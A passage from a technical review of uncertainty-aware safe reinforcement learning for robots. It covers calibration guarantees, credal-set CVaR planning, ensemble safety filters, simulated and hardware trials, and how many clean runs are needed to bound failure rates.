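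Another approach is to detect unfamiliar states and avoid them. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses familiar states to calibrate the detection threshold, which guarantees a limit on how often the detector rejects a familiar state. The guarantee does not cover how often it accepts an unfamiliar one, which depends on how well the underlying score separates familiar from unfamiliar states.

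A more direct remedy is to calibrate each region separately. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses camera images to identify where a simple dynamics model is accurate and where it is not, and takes its calibration data from environments that look similar. This could give a robot wider margins on ice than on carpet, provided the data include ice and the camera can tell it from a wet floor.

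The shortcut shows how little a small calibration set can guarantee. After 20 runs that all returned 10, conformal prediction gives at least a 20/21 chance (95.2%) that the next run will return 10 or more, but the true chance is 90%. The guarantee still holds because it averages over all the sets of 20 runs that the robot might have had. In 88% of those sets, at least one run crashes, and the method then gives −100 as its lower limit, which is always correct. These cases raise the average enough to meet the guarantee, but they don't protect a robot whose first 20 runs all went well.

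Guaranteeing higher reliability in a dangerous region requires many more calibration cases from that region. With n cases, the method can guarantee coverage of at most n/(n + 1) unless its interval includes every possible outcome. A 99% guarantee therefore needs at least 99 cases, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999. Unless a simulator reproduces the danger accurately, the robot must enter the region that many times to collect them.

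## Safety experiments in simulation

Badly scaled uncertainty estimates may still steer an agent away from danger, so experiments also need to test whether agents that use them have fewer accidents. A clean experiment would keep the data, the planner and the degree of risk aversion the same, and change only whether the agent takes its uncertainty about the dynamics into account. Few experiments do this, and most also change how cautious the agent is overall, how much computation it uses or how it learns.

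### The same rule on fitted crash rates and on a credal set

The driving task of Löhr and colleagues comes closest to a clean comparison. A car moves on a grid with 64 free cells. The reward is −1 for each step, +40 for reaching the goal, and −8 for a crash, which ends the drive. The short route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash. Its average return is 20.4, while the 26-step detour always returns 14. At τ = 0.1, however, the short route's CVaR is about −12, because more than a tenth of the drives end in a crash. A CVaR agent that knew the true crash rates would take the detour.

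Three agents plan from the same fixed data. One maximises expected return under the fitted crash rates, and another applies CVaR at τ = 0.1 to those rates. The third applies the same CVaR rule to a credal set, which contains every crash rate that makes a cell's record at least 15% as likely as the fitted rate does. After k observations without a crash, the highest rate in the set is 1 − 0.15^(1/k):

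| Observations of a hazard cell, all without a crash | Fitted crash rate | Highest rate in the credal set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 85% |
| 8 | 0 | 21% |
| 20 | 0 | 9% |

Löhr and colleagues varied the number of observations per hazard cell from 1 to 50. For each number, they drew 150 datasets, had every agent plan a route from each dataset, and simulated each route 1,000 times under the true crash rates.

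The agent that maximised expected return crashed on 27% of drives and had a mean return of 19.1. The agent that applied CVaR to the fitted rates became safe only once the data contained enough crashes. The agent with the credal set never crashed, even with one observation per hazard cell.

Both parts of the credal agent's rule contribute to this result. After 20 clean observations, the set's upper limit is 9%, so the set no longer contains the true rate of 10%. But three cells at 9% each still give a 25% chance of a crash. The worst tenth of drives are then all crashes, so the agent rejects the route under CVaR.

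A larger map gave similar results. It has 8,126 free cells and a belt of hazard cells twelve rows deep, with a crash rate of 1.2% per cell. The direct route crashes on 13.5% of drives and returns 169.4 on average, compared with 164 for the detour. Over 30 datasets for each number of observations, the agents did as follows:

| Observations per hazard cell | Expected return, fitted rates | CVaR, fitted rates | CVaR, credal set |
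| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 67 | about 13% crashes | about 13% crashes | no crashes |
| 90 | about 13% crashes | crosses the hazard in 73% of datasets | no crashes |
| 167 to 400 | about 13% crashes | safe | no crashes |

Sixty-seven observations per cell are too few for a crash rate of 1.2%, because the planner can choose among many cells. The chance that a given cell has no recorded crash is 0.988⁶⁷, or 45%, and the car can move diagonally from one such cell to another. The planner can therefore easily find a route through cells with few or no recorded crashes, although these cells are as dangerous as the rest. Choosing such a route is another case of model exploitation. With 167 observations per cell, only 13% of cells have no recorded crash, and such routes become rare. On the small map, the agent that maximised expected return also went around hazard cells with recorded crashes,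 and in some datasets this took it through a fourth hazard cell.

### What the driving task isolates

The two CVaR agents use the same data, planning objective and value of τ, so comparing them isolates the effect of the credal set. The experiment has no fourth agent that plans for the worst crash rate in the set but ignores the tail of the returns. With enough data, such an agent would take the short route, which has the higher expected return even at the true crash rate. The task therefore needs both the credal set, to handle uncertainty about the crash rate, and CVaR, to avoid rare bad outcomes even when the rate is known.

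Acting safely lowers average return by 31% relative to the short route on the small map and by 3% on the larger one. Risk aversion accounts for the whole reduction, because a CVaR agent that knew the true rates would accept it too. The credal set makes the agent cautious earlier, but not more cautious in the end.

A weakness of the design is that an agent could score perfectly by simply avoiding rarely observed cells, because every such cell on these maps is dangerous and the data contain at least 1,000 observations of every other cell. The experiment therefore measures how well a credal set prevents accidents when data are scarce, but not how often it makes an agent avoid something harmless.

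Even the safe cells have some uncertainty left. With 1,000 clean observations each, the highest crash rate in a cell's set is 0.19%, which adds up to 4.6% over the 25 cells of the detour. With 100 observations each, it would add up to about 38%. The agent would then score the detour below the hazard route and drive into the hazard, because a crash late in a long drive comes after more step penalties. Löhr and colleagues note that the agent prefers the detour only if the data cover it well enough.

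Their simulated hospital triage task does penalise false alarms. It is a one-step decision without dynamics, but it tests the same rule. Sending home a patient with sepsis has a cost of 20, while admitting a healthy patient to intensive care has a cost of 8. The training data contain only six patients with an unusual form of sepsis. The credal agent's average cost on its worst tenth of decisions was 6.7, compared with 10.2 for an agent that minimised expected cost under fitted probabilities. Its mean cost over all decisions was higher, at 1.97 compared with 1.63.

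Applying the rule to fitted probabilities also reduced the tail, but the mean cost was roughly three times as high because the rule sent nearly everyone to intensive care. The same happened with a credal set built from an ensemble. Avoiding excessive caution therefore depends on how the designer builds the set of plausible models, not just on having one. When the training data contained 30 of the unusual cases, the ensemble's set did about as well as the new set.

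### Checking a constraint on thirty models or on their mean

Vignola and colleagues tested their sampling algorithm on two tasks in which the agent learns as it acts. In one, the agent has to swing up a pendulum while limiting the pendulum's angular speed. In the other, it has to swing up a pole on a cart while keeping the cart near the centre. The agent models the dynamics with a Gaussian process and checks its cost constraint on 30 models sampled from that process. A baseline checks the constraint only on the process's mean prediction.

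Over five seeds, the agent with 30 models stayed within its cost limit in every episode of both tasks and reached nearly optimal returns. The baseline exceeded the limit in both tasks.

The cost on the cart-pole task, which is the cart's distance from the centre at each step, helps to explain the difference. If half the plausible models predict that a plan moves the cart 1 m to the left and the other half predict 1 m to the right, the mean prediction leaves the cart at the centre, with a cost of 0. An agent that plans with the mean would therefore consider the plan safe, even though its cost is 1 under every individual model.

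This experiment compares an agent that accounts for uncertainty about the dynamics with one that ignores it. Both agents constrain an expected cost, so neither is averse to randomness, and the experiment does not show whether using CVaR with the fitted model would have worked as well. The agents also differ in computation, because the first simulates each plan under 30 sampled models and the second simulates it once, under the mean model. The planner enforces the cost limit with a penalty on the excess cost, summed over the sampled models. If both agents use the same penalty weight, a plan that breaks the limit under all 30 models is penalized much more than it would be under the mean model alone.

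The main runs also departed from the theory. They drew a new prediction at every step instead of keeping one sampled function for the whole trajectory. Vignola and colleagues therefore compared this shortcut with two methods that keep complete functions, drawn either before learning or from the updated model:

| Sampling method | Final reward, pendulum | Final reward, cart-pole | Cost limit exceeded |
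| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functions drawn before learning | −190.3 | −274.8 | never |
| Functions drawn from the updated model | −195.6 | −275.1 | slightly, on cart-pole |
| New draw at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | never |

Only one method exceeded the cart-pole limit of 1.5, by an average of 0.025 in the worst of its evaluation trajectories. The method closest to the theory stayed within the limit, which supports the idea behind the theorem, although it used 30 samples, far fewer than the theorem requires. Redrawing at every step can greatly understate a persistent error, as it did for the robot with uneven wheels, but it caused no violations here, apparently because neither task contains a persistent error large enough to show the difference.

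Accounting for uncertainty reduced return only slightly on these tasks. On the pendulum, the new algorithm also reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that ignores reward while it explores. Vignola and colleagues tried versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes, whereas their agent can collect reward from the beginning.

### From Gaussian processes to neural ensembles

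For larger tasks, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of five neural networks. They used tasks from Safety Gym and the Real-World RL suite: steering a robot to a goal, driving a simulated race car, balancing a pole on a cart, and controlling a humanoid and a four-legged robot. The agent first trained offline on a fixed dataset, then continued learning online in the simulator. Each experiment had five offline runs, each followed by five online runs that shared a starting point, for a total of 25 online runs.

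The new agent stayed within its cost limit throughout online training on every task. MBPO, a model-based algorithm with no safety mechanism, exceeded the limit on some of them. The second baseline was SOOPER, the algorithm with a cautious fallback policy. The new agent earned higher rewards than the safe baselines. A version of the agent that averaged the five networks' cost estimates earned similar rewards but stayed within the limit less consistently.

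The last comparison is the most informative, but it does not separate the effect of epistemic uncertainty from that of general conservatism. The full agent has to satisfy the constraint under all five cost estimates, so even the highest must be within the limit. The highest of five independent Gaussian errors averages 1.16 standard deviations above zero. Requiring all five estimates to meet the limit would therefore make the agent more cautious than averaging them, even if all five networks described the dynamics equally well and their estimates differed only through training noise.

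A fairer baseline would average the estimates but use a lower budget, chosen so that both agents earn the same return. If the full agent still exceeded its limit less often, the ensemble would be making it cautious in the right places. Without this baseline, the full agent may have fewer violations simply because its limit is effectively stricter. On the cart-pole task, larger ensembles left more room below the limit but slightly lowered the return, which is consistent with both explanations.

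### A filter that keeps to familiar dynamics

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, used epistemic uncertainty to define a boundary that the agent should not cross. Their method, Dyna-SAuR, trains a policy alongside a safety filter, which replaces the policy's proposed action with the nearest action it permits. The designer has to provide some initial data and specify which states count as failures, but not which states lead to failure.

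The method repeats these steps:

1. Fit an ensemble of probabilistic networks to the data.
2. Treat a state and action as certain if the epistemic part of the prediction's entropy, a measure of its spread, is below a threshold.
3. Train the filter in simulated trajectories from the ensemble. It earns 1 for every step on which the state is safe and the prediction certain. Otherwise it receives −1/(1 − γ), and the trajectory ends.
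4. Train the policy with the filter in place, both in the ensemble and in the environment. The policy loses reward in proportion to how far the filter changes its actions.
5. Add the new data, refit the ensemble, and train a new filter and a new policy from scratch.

Step 3 therefore counts leaving the region of certain predictions as a failure, even if nothing dangerous happens. As the data grow, the ensemble's predictions become certain for more states and actions, so the next filter can permit more of them.

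The filter's output is a vector u, which defines a linear boundary through the space of actions. Permitted actions a satisfy

w · a ≥ b, where w = u/|u| and b = (2|u| − 1)(|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

For a single action between −1 and 1, such as a push on a cart, u = 0.75 gives w = 1 and b = 0.5, so the filter changes a proposed action of −0.2 to 0.5. With u = 0.1, the boundary is at −0.8 and the filter leaves −0.2 unchanged. Training penalises large values of |u| so that the filter intervenes as little as possible. A linear boundary is exact only when the action enters the dynamics linearly.

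The value Q that the filter learns has a direct interpretation. The expected number of steps before a failure or an uncertain prediction is at least

log( (1 − Q(1 − γ))/2 ) / log γ

With γ = 0.99, Q lies between −100 and 100, and a value of 50 corresponds to at least 138 steps in the learned model. This bound holds in the real environment only if the model is accurate wherever the ensemble's members agree.

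### How much safer the filter was

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart has to carry a balanced pole to a goal near its physical limits. The other is a two-legged walker with 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. They compared it with three other algorithms:

- PPO-Lagrangian, which puts an adjustable weight on expected cost and does not use a dynamics model.
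- DH-RL, which learns a similar filter by interacting directly with the simulator.
- Infoprop-Dyna, which uses the same kind of learned model but has no safety mechanism.

Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any other algorithm on both tasks. On the cart task, it failed at most once per seed. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL cannot learn directly from a fixed dataset, so they first interacted with the environment for as many steps as the initial dataset contained, and failures during this period did not count.

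Among the three algorithms with a safety mechanism, Dyna-SAuR had the highest return on the cart task and about the same return as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker. Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety mechanism, had a higher return than all three on both tasks, so safety came with a lower return. On the cart task, the region where Dyna-SAuR's predictions were certain grew far beyond the initial data, and the return rose with it. On the walker, the region grew less and the return stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues consider this a limitation of the method in high-dimensional spaces, where it does not seek out informative data.

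A hundredfold reduction is much too large to be due to chance, but the comparison does not show how much of it comes from accounting for epistemic uncertainty. Infoprop-Dyna lacks the whole filter, and the other two algorithms also lack the learned model. Measuring the effect of uncertainty would require a test that keeps the model and the filter but stops treating uncertain predictions as failures. On the cart task, Eisele and colleagues instead removed the new formula for the boundary, the penalty on intervention, and the extra training from difficult starting states. Without the new formula, the method failed to learn a reliable filter that still allowed high returns, and without the extra starting states it had more failures. So part of the improvement comes from better filter training rather than from accounting for uncertainty.

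Dyna-SAuR also uses a lot of computation because it retrains the filter and the policy in every iteration, with many parallel simulated trajectories. This may be worthwhile if failures on a real machine are expensive, but the algorithms used very different amounts of computation for similar amounts of real experience. None of the baselines optimises the tail of the cost, so these experiments do not compare caution about model uncertainty with optimising CVaR either.

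### Earlier tests with fixed data and altered dynamics

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes tested 1R2R, which applies one risk measure to the average of an ensemble, on fixed datasets from deterministic and random environments. It performed strongly on the deterministic tasks and outperformed existing methods on risk-averse objectives in the random ones. Testing in both settings is useful because the deterministic tasks mostly isolate epistemic uncertainty. In random environments, a better result does not show how much of the improvement came from avoiding unfamiliar actions and how much from avoiding noisy ones.

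Queeney and Benosman trained agents in one simulated environment and tested them in versions with altered physical properties, which most safety experiments do not do. Policies trained with their risk measure over models kept good returns and satisfied safety constraints across a range of alterations. Their approach separates aversion to model uncertainty from aversion to noise better than 1R2R does. But the designer chooses the spread of models, so the results are evidence that the method can prepare agents for a chosen range of changes. The experiments do not test whether an agent can recognise from its own data where its model is wrong.

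### When the tail of the cost can be controlled

All these comparisons assume that a safe policy with a reasonable return exists and that the algorithm can find it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested this assumption on Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated tasks. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and has a cost budget of 25. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. They call a policy tail-safe if this average, the CVaR of the cost at level 0.1, is within the budget.

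Five standard algorithms that constrain expected cost failed this test on three navigation tasks, in which a robot has to avoid hazards on its way to a goal or a button. Their worst episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On the easiest task, one algorithm's mean cost was 19, which is within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint, including one that estimated the distribution of future cost for each state and action and penalised its upper tail. None of the 17 policies they measured on the easiest task was tail-safe. As the cost penalty increased, return fell towards zero, but the CVaR of the cost stayed above about 130.

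They also tested an algorithm of their own, OQ-SAC, against SAC-Lagrangian, a version of Soft Actor Critic with an adjustable weight on expected cost. The averages below are over three seeds, except for five in the case of OQ-SAC on Walker2d:

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: CVaR of cost | SAC-Lagrangian: return | SAC-Lagrangian: CVaR of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
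| Hopper (hopping) | 2,877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d (walking) | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 (navigation) | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 (navigation) | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 (navigation) | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe with every seed on three of the four locomotion tasks, and with four of five seeds on Walker2d. Its return was about 12% lower than SAC-Lagrangian's on HalfCheetah and 9% lower on Ant, but higher on the other two locomotion tasks. On the navigation tasks, neither algorithm was tail-safe or achieved much. OQ-SAC's mean cost on PointPush1 was 20, within the budget, but almost all of it came from the worst tenth of episodes.

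OQ-SAC has no dynamics model, so success on locomotion does not depend on caution about one. While collecting data, it explores optimistically by assuming that an action has a low cost when its networks disagree about it. Tetteh and Fleming tested it without this exploration method and, separately, without the focus on the tail of the cost, and both versions were still tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In single-seed comparisons, ordinary algorithms trained with a lower cost budget were also tail-safe. An uncertainty-aware method can therefore show a large safety gain on such tasks even when a stricter budget would have achieved the same gain.

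Tetteh and Fleming suggest that tail cost can be controlled when episodes that are both safe and successful are common. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and in 99.5% on Walker2d, with high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of its episodes were safe, though some of these had high returns. The explanation is partly circular, because a policy whose episodes are nearly all safe will usually have a low tail cost. Tetteh and Fleming present the relationship as an association, and it can't be separated from other differences between locomotion and navigation using these tasks.

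Another experiment varied the number of hazards on the easiest navigation task. With one, four and eight hazards, OQ-SAC's return stayed near 27, while the CVaR of its cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With sixteen hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the CVaR rose to 397. The result for two hazards did not fit this pattern. No setting was tail-safe, and each figure comes from a single seed.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest as one possible explanation that hazards lie where the robot has to go. This would account for a conflict between safety and return, but not for policies that achieve neither. A robot that stayed on a safe patch of floor would also earn no return, but it would incur no cost from fixed hazards. The algorithms did not learn even this simple policy, so at least part of the failure comes from how they learn.

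### What the benchmarks leave out

Apart from the driving grids, which have random crashes by design, most tasks in these studies have little randomness in their dynamics. Safety-Gymnasium and the walker of Eisele and colleagues run on MuJoCo, a physics simulator that normally gives the same next state whenever the state and action are the same. Eisele and colleagues describe the randomness of control environments as typically mild. A method that guards against noise has little opportunity to help in such environments, so it is not a fair comparison when a method that acts on epistemic uncertainty outperforms it. These tasks also cannot show whether a method confuses epistemic uncertainty with noise.

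The variation in Tetteh and Fleming's navigation tests comes mainly from the arrangement of hazards, which changes every episode. The policy always takes its preferred action, so if the physics is also deterministic, the arrangement and starting position determine the whole episode. The worst tenth of episodes are then those with arrangements that the policy handles badly. For an agent that could observe the full arrangement, the policy's future cost from any state would then have no spread, so its CVaR would equal its mean. The risk-averse critic estimates the tail of future cost from each state, while the test takes the worst tenth of episodes across arrangements. This difference may be one reason why penalising the predicted tail did not reduce the measured one.

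Only Queeney and Benosman tested policies under dynamics that differed from those of training. Rearranging the hazards creates a new situation but doesn't change how the robot moves. In the other studies, an agent that learns online can eventually correct its model for the test environment, and an offline agent learns from data collected there. Those studies' results therefore provide little evidence of how safe a policy would be with worn tyres, a heavier load or a different floor.

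The costs are also mild compared with real accidents. In Safety-Gymnasium's locomotion tasks, each step above a speed limit costs 1, so a robot can exceed the limit on 25 steps and stay within the budget. It can usually become safe by running more slowly, without predicting a rare event. Tetteh and Fleming note that they used low-dimensional observations and a single kind of cost, so their results do not cover camera images or several constraints at once.

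The number of test episodes limits what these experiments can show about rare accidents. If a policy has no accidents in 100 episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its accident rate is still about 3% per episode. At that rate, a robot that makes 20 trips a day, with each trip counted as an episode, would average more than one accident every two days.

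## Trials on physical robots and evidence from deployed systems

Physical robots have delays, wear and contact forces that no simulator reproduces exactly, so hardware trials test whether an agent is cautious enough under real dynamics. The trials are small because each run takes time and someone often has to reset the robot. They can reveal large differences between methods, but they have far too few runs to show that accidents are rare.

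### A race car that learns on the track

Vignola and colleagues tested the neural version of their algorithm on a remote-controlled race car that has to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. A motion-capture system measures the car's state as seven numbers, and the policy sets two controls 60 times a second. Measurements arrive late and commands take effect late, so the same measurement can precede different movements, depending on which commands have not yet reached the motors. To reduce this hidden-state problem, the agent receives the measurements and controls from the last five steps, which makes 5 × (7 + 2) = 45 inputs.

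The group first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy, and trained five dynamics networks and the cost estimates on them. The agent then learned on the car for 75 episodes, with three random seeds. The cost of an episode is the kinetic energy the car loses in collisions, and the budget is 15. Because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, one collision at 2 m/s counts as much as four at 1 m/s. The budget allows light contact with the tyres, so a "safe" episode is one without hard collisions.

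The baseline started from the same data, model and cost estimates as the full agent, but it had to keep only the average of the five cost estimates within the budget, rather than all five. Vignola and colleagues report that the full agent improved on the starting policy's reward and stayed safe throughout, while the baseline had higher costs during learning.

Their curves show averages over three seeds, which can hide a bad run. For example, costs of 5, 5 and 30 would average 13.3, which is within the budget. As in simulation, the comparison does not separate the effect of epistemic uncertainty from that of general caution. Since the safety theorem does not cover neural ensembles, the case for this version depends on such experiments.

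The setup follows that of Wendl and colleagues, who also validated their algorithm SOOPER on hardware and regard the result as evidence that their theory carries over to the real world. A successful trial shows that the method can work on a real machine, but it cannot confirm the theorem's assumptions, because an agent may stay safe even when those assumptions are false.

### A safety filter for a robot that plays Jenga

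Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter for a robot arm with two cameras. The arm has to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top without knocking the tower over. The filter uses a Dreamer-type latent world model and a classifier that recognises known failures.

Such a filter can become unsafe if it is trained on false predictions. In a simulated driving task, the model's training data had no examples of a car entering one of the forbidden zones. When the model simulated a car driving into that zone, it wrongly predicted that the car would be somewhere safe a moment later. A filter trained on this sequence would treat driving into the zone as harmless.

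Seo and colleagues therefore count an uncertain prediction as a failure, much as Dyna-SAuR does. Their method has these steps:

1. Train the world model on recorded trajectories, then freeze it.
2. Train five small networks to predict the next latent code, with a mean and a variance, from the current code and action.
3. Score each transition by how much the five predictions disagree, and use held-out trajectories to set a threshold.
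4. In imagined trajectories, train a fallback policy that avoids both known failures and scores above the threshold. Train a value function that estimates how close the robot will come to either if it does its best to avoid them.
5. In operation, predict the result of each proposed action. If its value is above a small margin, the robot executes the action. Otherwise it executes the fallback action, or stops if that also leads to an uncertain prediction.

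The disagreement score is

u = H(average of the five predicted distributions) − average of H(each predicted distribution)

where H is a form of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. As in the law of total variance, subtracting the part that the networks attribute to noise leaves the epistemic part. Suppose two networks predict means of 0 and 4. If each gives a variance of 1, the score is 0.68. If each gives a variance of 25, their predictions largely overlap and the score is 0.08.

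For Jenga, the group calibrated the threshold on 30 trajectories. They found the score that 90% of each trajectory's steps stay below, then used the 28th smallest of these 30 scores as the threshold. With a probability of at least 90%, a new trajectory of the same kind will have at least 90% of its steps below the threshold. Like other thresholds calibrated on familiar data, this one limits only false alarms. With so few trajectories, about one calibration set in 20 would give a threshold so low that fewer than roughly 80% of familiar trajectories would meet this 90%-of-steps condition.

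The filter's value depends on the worst moment of a trajectory, so later success cannot make up for an earlier failure. This helps with the attraction towards familiar codes that Berger and colleagues described, because an uncertain step still counts even if the imagined trajectory later returns to familiar codes. The filter does not protect against errors that grow while disagreement stays low throughout.

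### Why the ensemble is separate

An ensemble inside the world model would be harder to train because the latent codes keep changing while the model learns. The model's transition network also learns by matching distributions, whereas standard ensemble training uses regression towards a fixed target. Once the world model is frozen, the codes stay fixed, so separate networks can be trained with ordinary regression. These networks are small enough for a desktop computer to produce a code and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds.

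In the simulated driving task, a filter with the separate ensemble kept the car safe in 96.7% of runs, compared with 92.5% for one with an ensemble inside the world model. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the small networks may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. These networks also all receive the same code, so their disagreement cannot reveal a hazard that the code leaves out.

### What the filter prevented

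A simulated version of the task, in which the arm removes the middle block from a stack of three, shows what each part of the filter contributes. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and ensemble spread, noise not separated | 54% | 18% | 28% |
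| Known failures and epistemic score | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Counting uncertain predictions as failures reduced accidents with either measure of uncertainty. Separating epistemic uncertainty from noise did not reduce accidents further, but the robot then finished its task much more often.

A filter trained with COMBO, which lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty, changed 55% of the robot's actions and still failed in 41% of runs. The filter with the epistemic score changed 38% of actions. This is better evidence than the race car results that knowing where the model is uncertain matters, beyond simply being more cautious everywhere.

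The training data for the physical arm consisted of 480 successful attempts, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. The group then replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, once through each of two filters. With the filter that used the epistemic score, the tower fell in 4 of the 50 replays. With the filter that recognised only known failures, it fell in 41, despite that filter's stricter margin. The epistemic filter changed 19% of the actions, and the known-failure filter changed 8%.

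The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact 95% interval for 4 failures in 50 runs extends from about 2% to 19%, so the remaining failure rate is uncertain. Because all 50 sequences were dangerous, the test does not measure how often the filter interferes with harmless commands. The commands were also recorded, so they did not change in response to corrections as a human operator's would, and the blocks always started in the same arrangement.

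Seo and colleagues point out that their filter considers only the expected violation, so it does not guard against unlucky outcomes. The risk-averse agent on the shortcut had the opposite limitation, since it allowed for bad luck but not for errors in its model.

### Walking and racing with learned models

In *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) trained a walking policy for ANYmal D, the four-legged robot whose model Singh later examined. They first called the method RWM-O and later RWM-U. An existing walking policy collected data by following speed commands as the robot moved inside a marked rectangle. They then trained the new policy entirely in a model learned from such data, without a physics simulator, and penalized disagreement among the ensemble's predictions.

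With the weight λ on this penalty at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it they collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot mostly stood still. A weight of 1 worked. The designer has to tune λ because, as Singh found, the disagreement has the wrong scale, and tuning it on the physical robot would risk the falls that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

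In simulation, Li and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty in the same kind of model, and the policies trained without it led to falls and collisions in the walking tasks. Their evidence from the physical robot is a video of the learned policy, which shows that a policy trained this way can walk, but not how often it falls or whether the penalty prevented falls on the real machine. The training data also came from a robot that could already walk, so the trial does not show how to collect the first data safely.

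*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which a policy learned to race the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot that falls over without constant correction. The policy controls the motor torques directly. In each round, a laptop gathered data from the robot and a computing cluster trained the policy in an ensemble of learned models. The robot then ran the new policy in the next round.

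A method called Infoprop generated the simulated trajectories. If a simulation picks a different ensemble member at each step, disagreement between members looks like extra noise. Infoprop instead merges the members' predictions, giving more weight to members that predict less noise. If two members predict means of 0 and 4, each with a variance of 1, the merged prediction has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. That would be a poor guess, so Infoprop stops the trajectory when disagreement is this strong and merges predictions only where the members nearly agree. It also stops when the total information lost over all steps is too large, so many small errors can end a trajectory too.

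After 11 minutes of real interaction, the policy clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a nonlinear model. This is good evidence that handling model error carefully reduces the data needed for learning. However, the comparison covered racing performance rather than safety, and a robot can learn quickly but still fall often during training. The same group's safety filter, Dyna-SAuR, also builds on Infoprop, but its hundredfold reduction in failures was measured in simulation.

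### What a clean record proves

If a robot fails with probability p on each independent run, its chance of completing N runs without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If each run takes two minutes, including the reset, the bound falls as follows:

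| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Testing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% | 1 hour |
| 225 | 1.3% | 7.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 hours |

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot's failure rate is at most one in 10,000 runs takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If the robot fails once during the test, it takes about 47,000 runs in total.

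The race car's policy changes as it learns, so even 225 episodes without a failure, the total across its three seeds, would not limit the final policy's failure rate to 1.3%. With no failures in one seed's 75 episodes, the 4% bound applies to the average failure probability of all the policies used. Suppose the first 70 policies never failed and the last five each had a 40% chance of failing. The average would be only 2.7%, and the chance of seeing no failure would be 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Testing the final policy would require stopping the learning and running that policy many times.

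Test runs also share conditions, so ten thousand clean runs on one floor are evidence about only that floor. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has trouble on fewer than 10% of the floors it might be used on, the robot must run without trouble on about 30 of them chosen at random.

Comparing two methods takes fewer runs when their failure rates are far apart. Fifty replays were plenty to distinguish failure rates of 8% and 82%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%, a trial would need about 2,300 runs per method.

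Testing dangerous situations on purpose makes better use of limited time. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves a dangerous command, and the filter fails to prevent an accident in 8% of those cases. The accident rate is then one in 12,500 trips, and estimating the 8% took only 50 tests. This estimate holds only if the tested commands resemble those in service and the filter causes no accidents on ordinary trips. The one-in-1,000 rate has to come from records of normal operation.

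### What records from deployed robots would need to contain

The methods' developers ran all these trials as experiments, and none covers robots in regular service. Records from regular service might not help, because many successful learning robots do not use a learned dynamics model. Frauenknecht and colleagues note that prominent results in drone racing and legged locomotion usually come from policies trained in an engineered simulator and then transferred to the robot. The logs of these robots contain no uncertainty estimates from a learned model unless the operator runs such a model alongside the policy.

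To link failures to a model's uncertainty, an operator would have to save each prediction and its uncertainty before the outcome is known, along with the proposed action, the executed action, the outcome and the version of the model. The log must also cover uneventful trips. Suppose a fleet has 10 crashes in 100,000 trips, and an uncertainty alarm precedes 8 of them. This sounds impressive, but its meaning depends on how often the alarm goes off:

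| Trips with an alarm | Crash rate with an alarm | Crash rate without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 0.002% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

In the first case, a crash is about 400 times as likely on a trip with an alarm. In the second, a crash is equally likely with or without an alarm.

When a safety filter stops a robot, nobody learns whether an accident would have followed, so useful and false alarms look the same in the log. If the robot is already safe enough to run without the filter, an operator could compute alarms in the background without acting on them. The operator could also repeat the stopped manoeuvres in a test area.

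An accident without an alarm may be bad luck or a sign that all members of the ensemble share an error. A single accident seldom shows which, but a record of many trips can. If the model predicted a 1% chance of a crash on each of 10,000 trips, there should be about 100 crashes. A total of 500 would point to an error in the model. Operators would need to make this comparison separately for different conditions, such as ice and dry ground.

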